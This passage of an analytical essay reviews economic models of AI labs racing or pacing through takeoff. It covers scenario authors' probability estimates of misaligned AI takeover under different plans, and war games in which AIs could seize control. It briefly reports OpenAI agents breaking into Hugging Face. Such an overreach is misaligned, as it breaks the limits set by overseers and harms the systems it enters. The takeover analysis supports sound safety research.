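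- 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) to each firm if both pace themselves, and
- 1/(*r* + λ − (α − β)) to each firm if both race.

Joint pacing is worth at least as much as racing if λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β). The discount rate cancels out, so the firms' impatience doesn't affect the result in this case. If safety improves half as fast as a racing firm's capability (*g* = 0.5) and α − β is 0.10, joint pacing is at least as good for both firms once the risk λ reaches 0.05, or about 5 percent a year.

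This comparison of two payoffs doesn't by itself show that pacing is an equilibrium, since North and South also prefer mutual caution but race anyway. Fudenberg and Koh prove separately that pacing becomes an equilibrium at the same point. Firms keep to it because one that speeds up can expect its rival to do the same, whereas North and South choose only once and can't respond to each other.

The model has a second, higher cutoff, (1 − *g*)α, below which racing is also an equilibrium. If α is 0.30 and β is 0.20, the cutoffs are 5 and 15 percent a year.

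| Risk above the threshold | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Racing, but not lasting joint pacing |
| 5% to 15% a year | Both racing and pacing |
| Above 15% a year | Pacing, but not constant racing |

Faster safety progress raises the threshold more quickly, so a firm that stays at the threshold gives up less growth. This lowers both cutoffs, which means alignment research makes firms more willing to slow down as well as making AI safer.

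Companies' beliefs about the danger could easily decide which row they are in. The AI Futures Project's example has a 75 percent chance of takeover over 18 months, or a rate of about 0.92 a year. With *g* at 0.5, joint racing would then pay better only if it multiplied profits more than sixfold each year. If the chance over the same period were 25 percent, profit growth of about 47 percent a year would be enough. Executives who race may therefore be acting sensibly on a lower estimate of the risk than their critics have.

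### What the firm in front does

In the pacing equilibrium, the follower always races to catch up with the leader. The leader either starts waiting for the follower at once, or first races some distance past the safety threshold and then pauses until safety or the follower catches up. If safety is already far behind, the leader never stops racing, because waiting would take too long and expose it to too much danger. This suggests that plans to slow down only at the last moment may fail, since a company that gets too far beyond what it can make safe may no longer find a pause worthwhile.

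Between the two cutoffs, the leader's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do after catching up. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, a firm at the safety threshold has a small lead. If it expects the follower to catch up and then stay at the threshold too, it slows down. If it expects the follower to keep racing, it races as well, because racing yields 0.3448 and slowing down yields 0.3396. That difference of about 1.5 percent is enough to put both firms on a path that is worse for each of them. An international agreement is one way to change such expectations, though a rival's record of slowing down or a domestic law might also change them.

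Above the higher cutoff, the leader slows down for a while even if its rival never will. A leader at the threshold can expect its profits to grow at *g*α − β if it slows down while its rival races behind it, compared with α − β if it races too. Slowing down alone is therefore more profitable when the risk is higher than the difference, (1 − *g*)α. This result relies on the assumption that only the more capable firm's technology creates risk, which favours the leader. In the model, a careless follower with slightly weaker AI is harmless until it takes the lead, but in reality it might cause a disaster while still behind.

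The model's other simplifications affect its results in different directions. Safety research advances at the same speed whatever the firms do, which leaves out the main reason for a company to spend its lead, namely to speed up that research during a pause. The firms also care only about their profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms cared about the harm to everyone else. Finally, the race never ends, whereas in Plan C the company is trying to reach handoff before its rivals do.

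### Why hidden progress makes restraint harder

Because AI companies keep their strongest models to themselves, Fudenberg and Koh also consider what happens when a firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay. A firm that cheats can build up a lead before its rival responds, and it keeps that lead because both firms race at full speed from then on.

In the example with cutoffs of 5 and 15 percent and a discount rate of 15 percent, their formula gives the longest delay that joint pacing can survive. That delay is six months if the risk is 5.5 percent a year, one year if it is 6 percent, and about three years if it is 8 percent. Above the higher cutoff, joint pacing can survive any delay. Delays of a few months would therefore matter only when the firms were already close to preferring a race. During takeoff, though, everything might happen much faster. If every rate in the example were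 ten times as large, a tolerable delay of one year would become about five weeks.

This gives Amodei's embedded evaluators a second purpose. They could shorten the delay by reporting on a company's internal models before release. Each company would then have less to gain by cheating and less reason to suspect its rivals of cheating.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, models trust more closely. It opens with a January 2026 event at which Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined it, and Amodei agreed. In the model, a firm that stops can never restart. Once the danger is high enough, if each firm immediately sees what the other does, one firm's decision to stop leads the other to stop too, because it no longer gains enough from continuing alone. A single company could therefore end the race without any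 agreement.

If each firm is slow to learn that the other has stopped, however, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. The same happens in every equilibrium if each firm thinks it too likely that the other is a fanatic who will never stop. Better monitoring doesn't always help, because at middling levels of trust, faster news can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

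Armstrong and colleagues reach the seemingly opposite result, that information makes races more dangerous, because each team in their model makes only one choice. Knowing more can only tell a leader how close its rival is. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what they see, so knowing more lets them reward restraint and punish cheating. Information can have both effects on real companies. An evaluator who confirmed that a company was keeping to a limit, without revealing how close it was to a breakthrough, might provide the useful information without most of the harmful kind.

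### Three labs and a common rule

Gan tries to quantify the difference between racing and following a common rule. Three equally advanced labs go through takeoff. At full speed, takeoff lasts as long and is as dangerous as in the AI Futures Project's example of a cap on risk. Each lab spends a fixed share of its compute, which it chooses, on capability research and another 5 percent on safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers.

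In one formal model of three AI labs, danger comes both from having powerful AI models and from training stronger ones. Safety knowledge reduces both dangers, and a year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later stage by nearly two thirds. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three. Arriving a year before a rival multiplies a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize over that rival by 2.5.

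| Arrangement | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The common rule cuts research compute to almost nothing but makes takeoff only about four times as long. Gan assumes that a lab's total compute doubles every six months, so even a tiny share eventually becomes a lot of compute. He also assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of progress.

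The rule is the single research share that would make the three labs best off as a group, counting the prize, the value of their businesses and their wish to have both soon. It isn't designed to benefit the public. The labs themselves would gain from slowing down, but none of them will do it.

Gan explains this by asking how much a month's delay must reduce accumulated risk to be worth accepting. For the labs as a group, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points is enough to make up for the wait. A racing lab needs 8.3 points, or 33 times as much. Of this, 0.25 again makes up for the wait, and 0.5 is needed because each lab bears only a third of the danger it adds. The other 7.5 makes up for the lab's lower chance of winning the prize if it slows down. The group doesn't count that loss, since one of the labs will win the prize anyway.

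The two causes make each other worse. If speed no longer helped a lab win the prize, the risk would fall from 75 to 12 percent. If each lab bore all the danger from its own research but still competed for the prize, the risk would fall to 33 percent. Making companies liable for the harm they do, as Buterin suggests, would address the second cause and might help a lot without ending the race.

Gan's common rule could be an ordinary national law, because the three labs can all be in one country. The law would have to bind all three, but it wouldn't need another state's consent. The labs could also lose their reason to race if each published every capability finding immediately, because none could then get ahead. In the model, they would slow down as much as under the rule, but the findings would also reach foreign rivals.

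### One lab's restraint

The benefit is much smaller if only one of the three labs slows down. The next table compares the risk when one lab limits its research to a given share with the risk when a rule limits all three to that share. If no lab limits its research, the risk is 75 percent.

| Restrained lab's research share | The other labs' response | Risk if one lab slows down | Risk if all three do |
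|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

In each row, one lab achieves less than a third of what the rule would. Most of that comes from the lab no longer adding much danger itself. If a lab cut its research to 0.06 percent and the others didn't react, the risk would fall to about 61 percent. The others' slowdown lowers it by only about four more points.

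In Gan's model, rivals might not slow down at all when one lab does. They become more likely to win, so they have more to lose in a disaster. But a little extra speed also improves their odds by more than it did before. Which effect is stronger depends on how valuable the prize is compared with the rest of a lab's business. With a smaller prize, rivals could respond to a modest slowdown by speeding up.

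This is strong evidence against relying on one of several evenly matched companies to slow the industry by example. It is weaker evidence against Plan C because Gan's restrained lab, unlike Greenblatt's, has no lead to use up and gives its spare compute to customers. A company following Plan C would use that compute for safety research and might share the results. Gan's labs can't share safety methods, so he doesn't measure the main way one careful company could make the others safer.

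### More safety work without a speed limit

Gan also considers a rule that makes every lab spend 25 percent of its compute on safety but doesn't limit its speed. The labs respond by raising the share they spend on research to the remaining 75 percent. Risk falls from 75.0 to 53.6 percent. If a common rule also set their research share, risk would fall to 4.1 percent.

Greater safety spending still lowers risk by more than 20 points, a large reduction for a policy that doesn't slow anyone down. But part of the benefit is lost because labs are less afraid to rush when research is safer. Gan probably exaggerates this effect. The labs in his model earn nothing from serving customers during takeoff, so they lose no revenue when they move compute away from customers. A real company would, and might not race so hard.

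Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord, whose controls and audits set no limit on speed. In his model the accord doesn't slow the race, because each lab gains as much as before from going faster. This follows almost directly from the assumptions, so it adds little to what the accord's text already shows. The more useful finding is that if audits made safety research more productive, the labs would again speed up and lose between 26 and 34 percent of the benefit. Gan doesn't try to judge how well the audits would work, and his model includes no equivalent of a board committee that delays a dangerous AI model.

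### How much the numbers depend on their inputs

The 18 months and the 75 percent risk in Gan's comparison are both assumptions. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their compute on research, and sets the strength of the contest so that they choose to. The model therefore shows how strong the contest must be if labs race at that speed, and how different a common rule would then look, but not whether real labs would race that fast.

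The general pattern holds under many changes to the model's assumptions. If takeoff at full speed lasts 36 months instead of 18, the common rule stretches it to 84 months and lowers the risk from 75 to 4 percent. If the risk at full speed is only 25 percent, the rule lowers it to 3.8 percent. The gain is then about 21 points instead of 69, and a racing lab needs 6.9 times as much benefit from delay as the group does. The results depend more on how useful safety research is. Gan sets this usefulness to match the AI Futures Project's guess that a careful regime would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent. If researchers learned nothing about safety from having more time, neither the labs nor a common rule would slow takeoff, since a longer takeoff would only add months of danger.

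The labs in Gan's model also pick one research share and keep it throughout, so they can't wait until late in takeoff to slow down or respond when a rival pulls ahead. He counts danger only until takeoff ends, assuming that AI still under human control then can help align its successors.

### A national rule with a foreign rival

The comparison between labs leaves out foreign competitors, which is its largest omission. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds one that starts six months behind, never slows down and learns about safety half as fast. The rule that gave 69 months and a 6 percent risk then fails, because the foreign project takes the lead after about 13.6 months.

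A less strict national rule can still help. The lowest constant research share that keeps the country ahead until its labs finish is 0.85 percent. The best share is 2.5 percent, which gives a 57 percent risk of catastrophe worldwide, compared with 80 percent if both countries race. More than half of the remaining risk comes from the foreign project.

The design of the rule also matters. The table shows worldwide risk under several policies that the leading country could adopt alone. The first column of figures assumes that all danger ends when either country finishes, perhaps because the winner can then protect everyone. The second assumes that the other country continues until it also finishes.

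| Leading country's policy | Danger ends with the first to finish | Both countries finish |
|---|---|---|
| Full-speed race | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause with extra safety research | 29% | 94% |
| 5% of compute for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| Only older models may help with research | 87% | 97% |
| Cap on monthly risk | 97% | 99% |

The last two policies resemble options that the AI Futures Project has proposed, and in the first column both are worse than racing. They lower the risk from the leading country's own labs, but they slow those labs mainly near the end of takeoff, so the foreign project can almost catch up when AI is most capable and most dangerous. Limits on compute spread the delay more evenly. The rival's catching up late is a problem for a cap on risk, which is attractive partly because it saves the delay for late in takeoff. However, Gan's rules don't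 change in response to the rival, while the AI Futures Project would have the government relax its limits if China sped up.

The two columns differ most for a pause. If the leader's safe AI can protect the world, a one-year pause cuts the risk from 80 to 29 percent, and acting alone looks very worthwhile. If it can't, the pause achieves almost nothing, because the rival eventually builds its own dangerous system. Both Armstrong and colleagues and Roussel and colleagues assume the favourable case, since the race in their models ends when one competitor wins.

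Even in the unfavourable case, the leader can lower the risk if its safety work spreads. With a 12-month pause, the risk falls from 94 to 62 percent if the rival learns about safety as fast as the leader, and to 47 percent if the rival keeps its slower programme but adopts half of the leader's safety progress.

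## How likely scenario writers think these paths are

Formal models take the danger of a race as an input. People who write AI scenarios try to estimate that danger, and also how likely governments and companies are to choose each path. These questions need separate answers. A treaty, for example, might be the safest path but add little to the chance of a good outcome, since rival states probably won't sign one. A company's hurried slowdown might still matter a great deal even if it is dangerous, because it could plausibly happen.

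The fullest set of estimates comes from *AI 2040*, which recommends a verified US-China slowdown (Plan A). Eli Lifland, one of its six authors, compared that plan with sabotaging China to gain time (Plan B), a slowdown under domestic regulation (C+), a slowdown by the leading company alone (C) and a race at nearly full speed (D). He assumed each attempt begins in early 2029 and gave a middle estimate across good and bad ways of carrying it out. Hamamoto reports Lifland's figures and some of his co-authors'. The table adds figures from Kokotajlo's interviews with 80,000 Hours and Lawfare, and converts chances of success into chances of failure.

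| Whose estimate | What it measures | A | B | C+ | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five *AI 2040* authors, 2026 | The plan happens | 3–15% | 8–15% | 8–25% | 10–20% | 25–50% |
| *AI 2040* authors, July 2026 | "Plan A (or something like it)" happens | 5–20% | – | – | – | – |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | The plan happens | 18% | – | – | – | 20% |
| Lifland, 2026 | Misaligned AI takes over | 28% | 50% | 55% | 60% | 75% |
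| Lifland, 2026 | The future falls short of "great" | 58% | 75% | 75% | 80% | 90% |
| Range across *AI 2040* authors, 2026 | Misaligned AI takes over | 19–30% | – | – | 20–70% | 45–90% |
| Greenblatt, 2026 | Misaligned AI takes over | – | – | – | 20% | 45% |
| Kokotajlo, 2026 | Misaligned AI takes over | – | – | – | 70% | 90% |
| Kokotajlo, July 2026 | "Total catastrophe" | 15% | – | – | – | – |

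All five authors who gave probabilities for the plans rated Plan D the most likely. They also think a deliberate slowdown without a treaty is more likely than Plan A. Their lowest figures for Plans B, C+ and C add up to 26 percent, while they give anything like Plan A at most 20 percent.

The table includes different kinds of failure. A dictator with an obedient AI would not count as a misaligned takeover, but would presumably keep the future from being great. By Lifland's figures, if takeover is avoided, the future has a 58 percent chance of being great under Plan A, 50 percent under Plan C and 40 percent under Plan D. The advantage he sees in a treaty therefore comes mostly from preventing takeover, and less from better outcomes once takeover is avoided.

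Kokotajlo's 15 percent for Plan A is lower than the 19 to 30 percent that he and his co-authors give for takeover alone. He may have been thinking of a fairly well-run version of the plan, whereas Lifland's comparison includes badly run ones.

The authors mostly agree about how dangerous a long, verified slowdown would be, but disagree about how much a leader could achieve without one. Their estimates of the probability of takeover differ by only 11 percentage points for Plan A, but by 50 for Plan C.

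### Why Kokotajlo changed his estimates

In early August, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Kokotajlo raised his estimate for Plan A from 15 to 18 percent and cut Plan D from 30 to 20 percent. He told 80,000 Hours that the incident was a more egregious alignment failure than he had expected to see by 2026. But he also thought governments and the public were taking the danger more seriously than he had expected, which made a better response more likely.

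On the Lawfare podcast, he said he was also encouraged that OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed their employees' call for the means to slow AI down. Until recently, he said, the companies' stated intention had basically been Plan D.

Plan A gained only three of the ten points that Plan D lost. The other seven must have gone to the plans in between, to a complete shutdown or to something not on the list. Kokotajlo made this revision before Amodei's essay on pacing and the White House Accord, so it doesn't reflect what the companies and the president did that autumn.

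### Multiplying one author's numbers

Each path's contribution to the total danger is the chance that it happens multiplied by the chance that it fails. Kokotajlo has given both numbers for Plans A and D. For all other paths, the table below uses his estimate for Plan C, a 70 percent chance of failure. This is a simplification because those paths include Plan B and a shutdown. The table also treats catastrophe and takeover as the same thing.

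| Path | Chance it happens, before and after the revision | Chance it fails | Points added to total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 15%, then 18% | 15% | 2, then 3 |
| Plan D | 30%, then 20% | 90% | 27, then 18 |
| Everything else | 55%, then 62% | 70% | 39, then 43 |
| Total | 100% | | 68, then 64 |

Before the revision, Plan D added about twelve times as much to the total risk as Plan A, because it was twice as likely and six times as dangerous. Doubling the risk under Plan A to 30 percent, the highest figure any author gives for takeover, would hardly change the total.

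More than half of the danger comes from the paths in between. The revision made Plan D a third less likely but lowered the total danger by only four percentage points, because most of that probability moved to paths that Kokotajlo probably considers nearly as bad. If the other paths failed only half the time, the total would be 57 percent before the revision and 52 percent after it.

### What a slowdown by one company is worth

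The table shows how many percentage points the total risk of takeover would fall if some effort made Plan D ten points less likely and another plan ten points more likely. Kokotajlo's figure for Plan A is his estimate of the risk of catastrophe. Greenblatt's figure for Plan A isn't in the first table, so his row uses the range across all the authors.

| Author | Ten points move from Plan D to Plan C | Ten points move from Plan D to Plan A |
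|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2 | 7.5 |
| Lifland | 1.5 | 4.7 |
| Greenblatt | 2.5 | 1.5 to 2.6 |

By Kokotajlo's estimates, making a treaty more likely is worth nearly four times as much as making a company's slowdown more likely by the same amount, while by Greenblatt's the two are worth about the same. Greenblatt can therefore help write a scenario that recommends Plan A and still think that most effort should go into Plans C and D, where people have a better chance of changing what happens. The estimates don't all rest on the same assumptions, so small differences in the table mean little, but the gap between Kokotajlo and Greenblatt is large.

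Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap calls takeover arguably the most likely outcome of Plan C, but Larsen puts the risk at about 70 percent and Greenblatt at about 20. Part of that gap must come from how hard they think alignment is. They agree in such detail on what a company should do that they can hardly be imagining different steps. They must disagree widely about how well the same steps would work, or about how well a real company would carry them out.

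The length of the lead matters most to people who expect the safety work to take between several months and a couple of years.

*AI 2040* also doubts that a company would get to use its whole lead. In its short story about Plan C, the president's talks with China fail because the United States won't let Chinese inspectors into its data centres. The leading company then grudgingly pauses. Its competitors catch up, and the companies tell the president that they could use 20 percent of their compute for safety and still move comfortably faster than China. AI then resumes building better AI, and *AI 2040* refers readers to the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* for the rest. It calls Plan C better than Plan D "but still a bad plan", because it expects the safety teams to be too small, too rushed and too optimistic about their own work.

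Trust in leaders has a surprisingly large effect on Lifland's estimates. He expects the most dangerous part of AI development, from automated coding to AI that could take over, to last about a year under Plan D and 1.1 years under Plan C. He thinks Plan C makes takeover 15 percentage points less likely, which the extra five weeks or so could hardly explain alone. A company willing to slow down would presumably also spend more on safety and take warnings more seriously, whereas Plan D requires it to spend as little as 1 percent of its resources on safety.

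Lifland estimates that Plan A would provide a million years of safety researchers' work, compared with 200 years under Plan D, and 200,000 times as much compute for safety. He still gives Plan A a 28 percent chance of ending in takeover. Either he expects large amounts of extra research to help less and less, or he thinks much of the remaining danger comes from mistakes that research doesn't prevent. Kokotajlo's main worry about Plan A is a mistake of that kind, in which regulators approve a dangerous system, probably early on.

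### Judgements without percentages

Barnett and Scher of MIRI are more pessimistic than most of the *AI 2040* authors about futures without a halt to AI development. They compare four possible futures and consider a halt the most credible way to avoid human extinction. They want governments to build the ability to stop development well before it is needed, and point out that the monitoring this requires would also help against terrorism and other threats, even if alignment proved easy.

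*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, an essay for planning for several possible futures at once, draws a further argument from their report, that of the four futures, a halt depends on the fewest conditions and has several ways of succeeding. That is a good reason to take a halt seriously, but the number of conditions matters less than how likely each one is. A plan with one condition that has a 10 percent chance of holding is less likely to work than a plan with four independent conditions that each have a 60 percent chance, since all four would hold about 13 percent of the time. Kokotajlo thinks any major deal with China is unlikely, so a halt may be improbable even if it depends on few conditions.

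An older essay, *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, is more hopeful. It sees a "nontrivial" chance of avoiding takeover even if the field working on the problem hardly grows. On this view, people can improve that chance with many separate measures and don't need a plan in which every step succeeds. This favours the paths without a treaty, since a better alignment method or a more careful company would help even if nothing else went right. But "nontrivial" could mean 10 percent or 50 percent, so the essay is compatible with most of the estimates in the first table.

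The European think tank CFG organises its five main scenarios by how fast AI improves and by whether one actor dominates its development or many compete, rather than around treaties. Each scenario has two endings. In worlds with many developers, much depends on defence. CFG notes that open-weight models help prevent concentrated power but require strong defences against misuse. The ten endings help readers think about futures they might otherwise ignore, but readers can't work out how likely a safe future is by counting the good ones.

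### What happens in the war games

Most of the AI Futures Project's roughly 100 war games start a few months before AI can fully automate AI research. Players take the roles of governments, companies and AIs, and each game covers about a year in six or seven turns. Usually the countries and companies race one another and put AIs in charge of more and more. By the end, the AIs could easily take over if they wanted to.

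Some of these games end without a takeover or a treaty, but only because the person playing the AIs decides that they are aligned, so the games provide no evidence about how hard alignment is. They are more useful for showing how people behave under pressure. In one game, AIs at several companies warned that they might not be able to align their successors and recommended a pause. The players running the companies told them to go faster. Real executives would have more to lose than the players did, but also more to gain by winning.

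About ten other games began with the United States and China already wanting something like Plan A. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that these went much better on average, though a few failed badly. In about two, governments restricted compute without making research transparent, and made little progress on alignment for several years. A new administration then removed the limits, and misaligned AIs took over. In another game, the AIs were aligned, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping.

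Ten games are too few to give a reliable failure rate. If three of ten independent games failed, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. The comparison is also unfair to the paths without a treaty, because the Plan A games begin after the two countries have decided to cooperate, which may be the hardest step. The project hasn't played a matching set of games in which a leading company has already committed to using its lead to work on safety, so the games can't show how much better Plan A is than Plan C.

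### How far to trust the estimates

Most of these numbers come from a small group of people who often work together. Greenblatt, who devised the lettered plans, is also one of the five authors who estimated how likely they are. Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander both worked on *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*, though Alexander says on Astral Codex Ten that he contributed less to the second and isn't listed as a co-author. Even the more independent scenarios have some connection to the group, since CFG sought informal feedback from existing scenario projects such as *AI 2027*. When these writers agree, they may be repeating a shared assumption, such as that AI will soon speed up AI research enormously. Their disagreements are more informative because they persist among people who have read the same evidence and discussed it together.

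The group also recommends Plan A, so its members have some reason to see the alternatives as worse. Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in his exact figures, but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. Greenblatt's numbers only partially support "substantially", at least for Plan C. The claim that Plan C is safer than Plan D is easier to defend, since Kokotajlo and Greenblatt both think so despite disagreeing widely about how dangerous each plan is.

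The group has a fairly good record of predicting the technology. According to Hamamoto, its August update found that AI was progressing 70 to 90 percent as fast as *AI 2027* had predicted. But its members still change their minds a good deal. Kokotajlo's middle estimate for when advanced AI would arrive was 2027 when he began writing that scenario and 2028 when he published it. It moved to 2030 in late 2025 and was back to about 2028 by August 2026. Government reactions are probably harder to predict, and Kokotajlo admits he doesn't trust anyone's predictions about AI politics. The direction of his change from 15 to 18 percent for Plan A is therefore more informative than the exact figures.

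Even well-calibrated estimates would not show how much safety a treaty adds. Governments that negotiated and carried out Plan A would probably be unusually competent and worried about AI, and they might also do well under Plan C. Some of Lifland's 32-point difference between the two plans may therefore come from imagining better governments rather than from the treaty.
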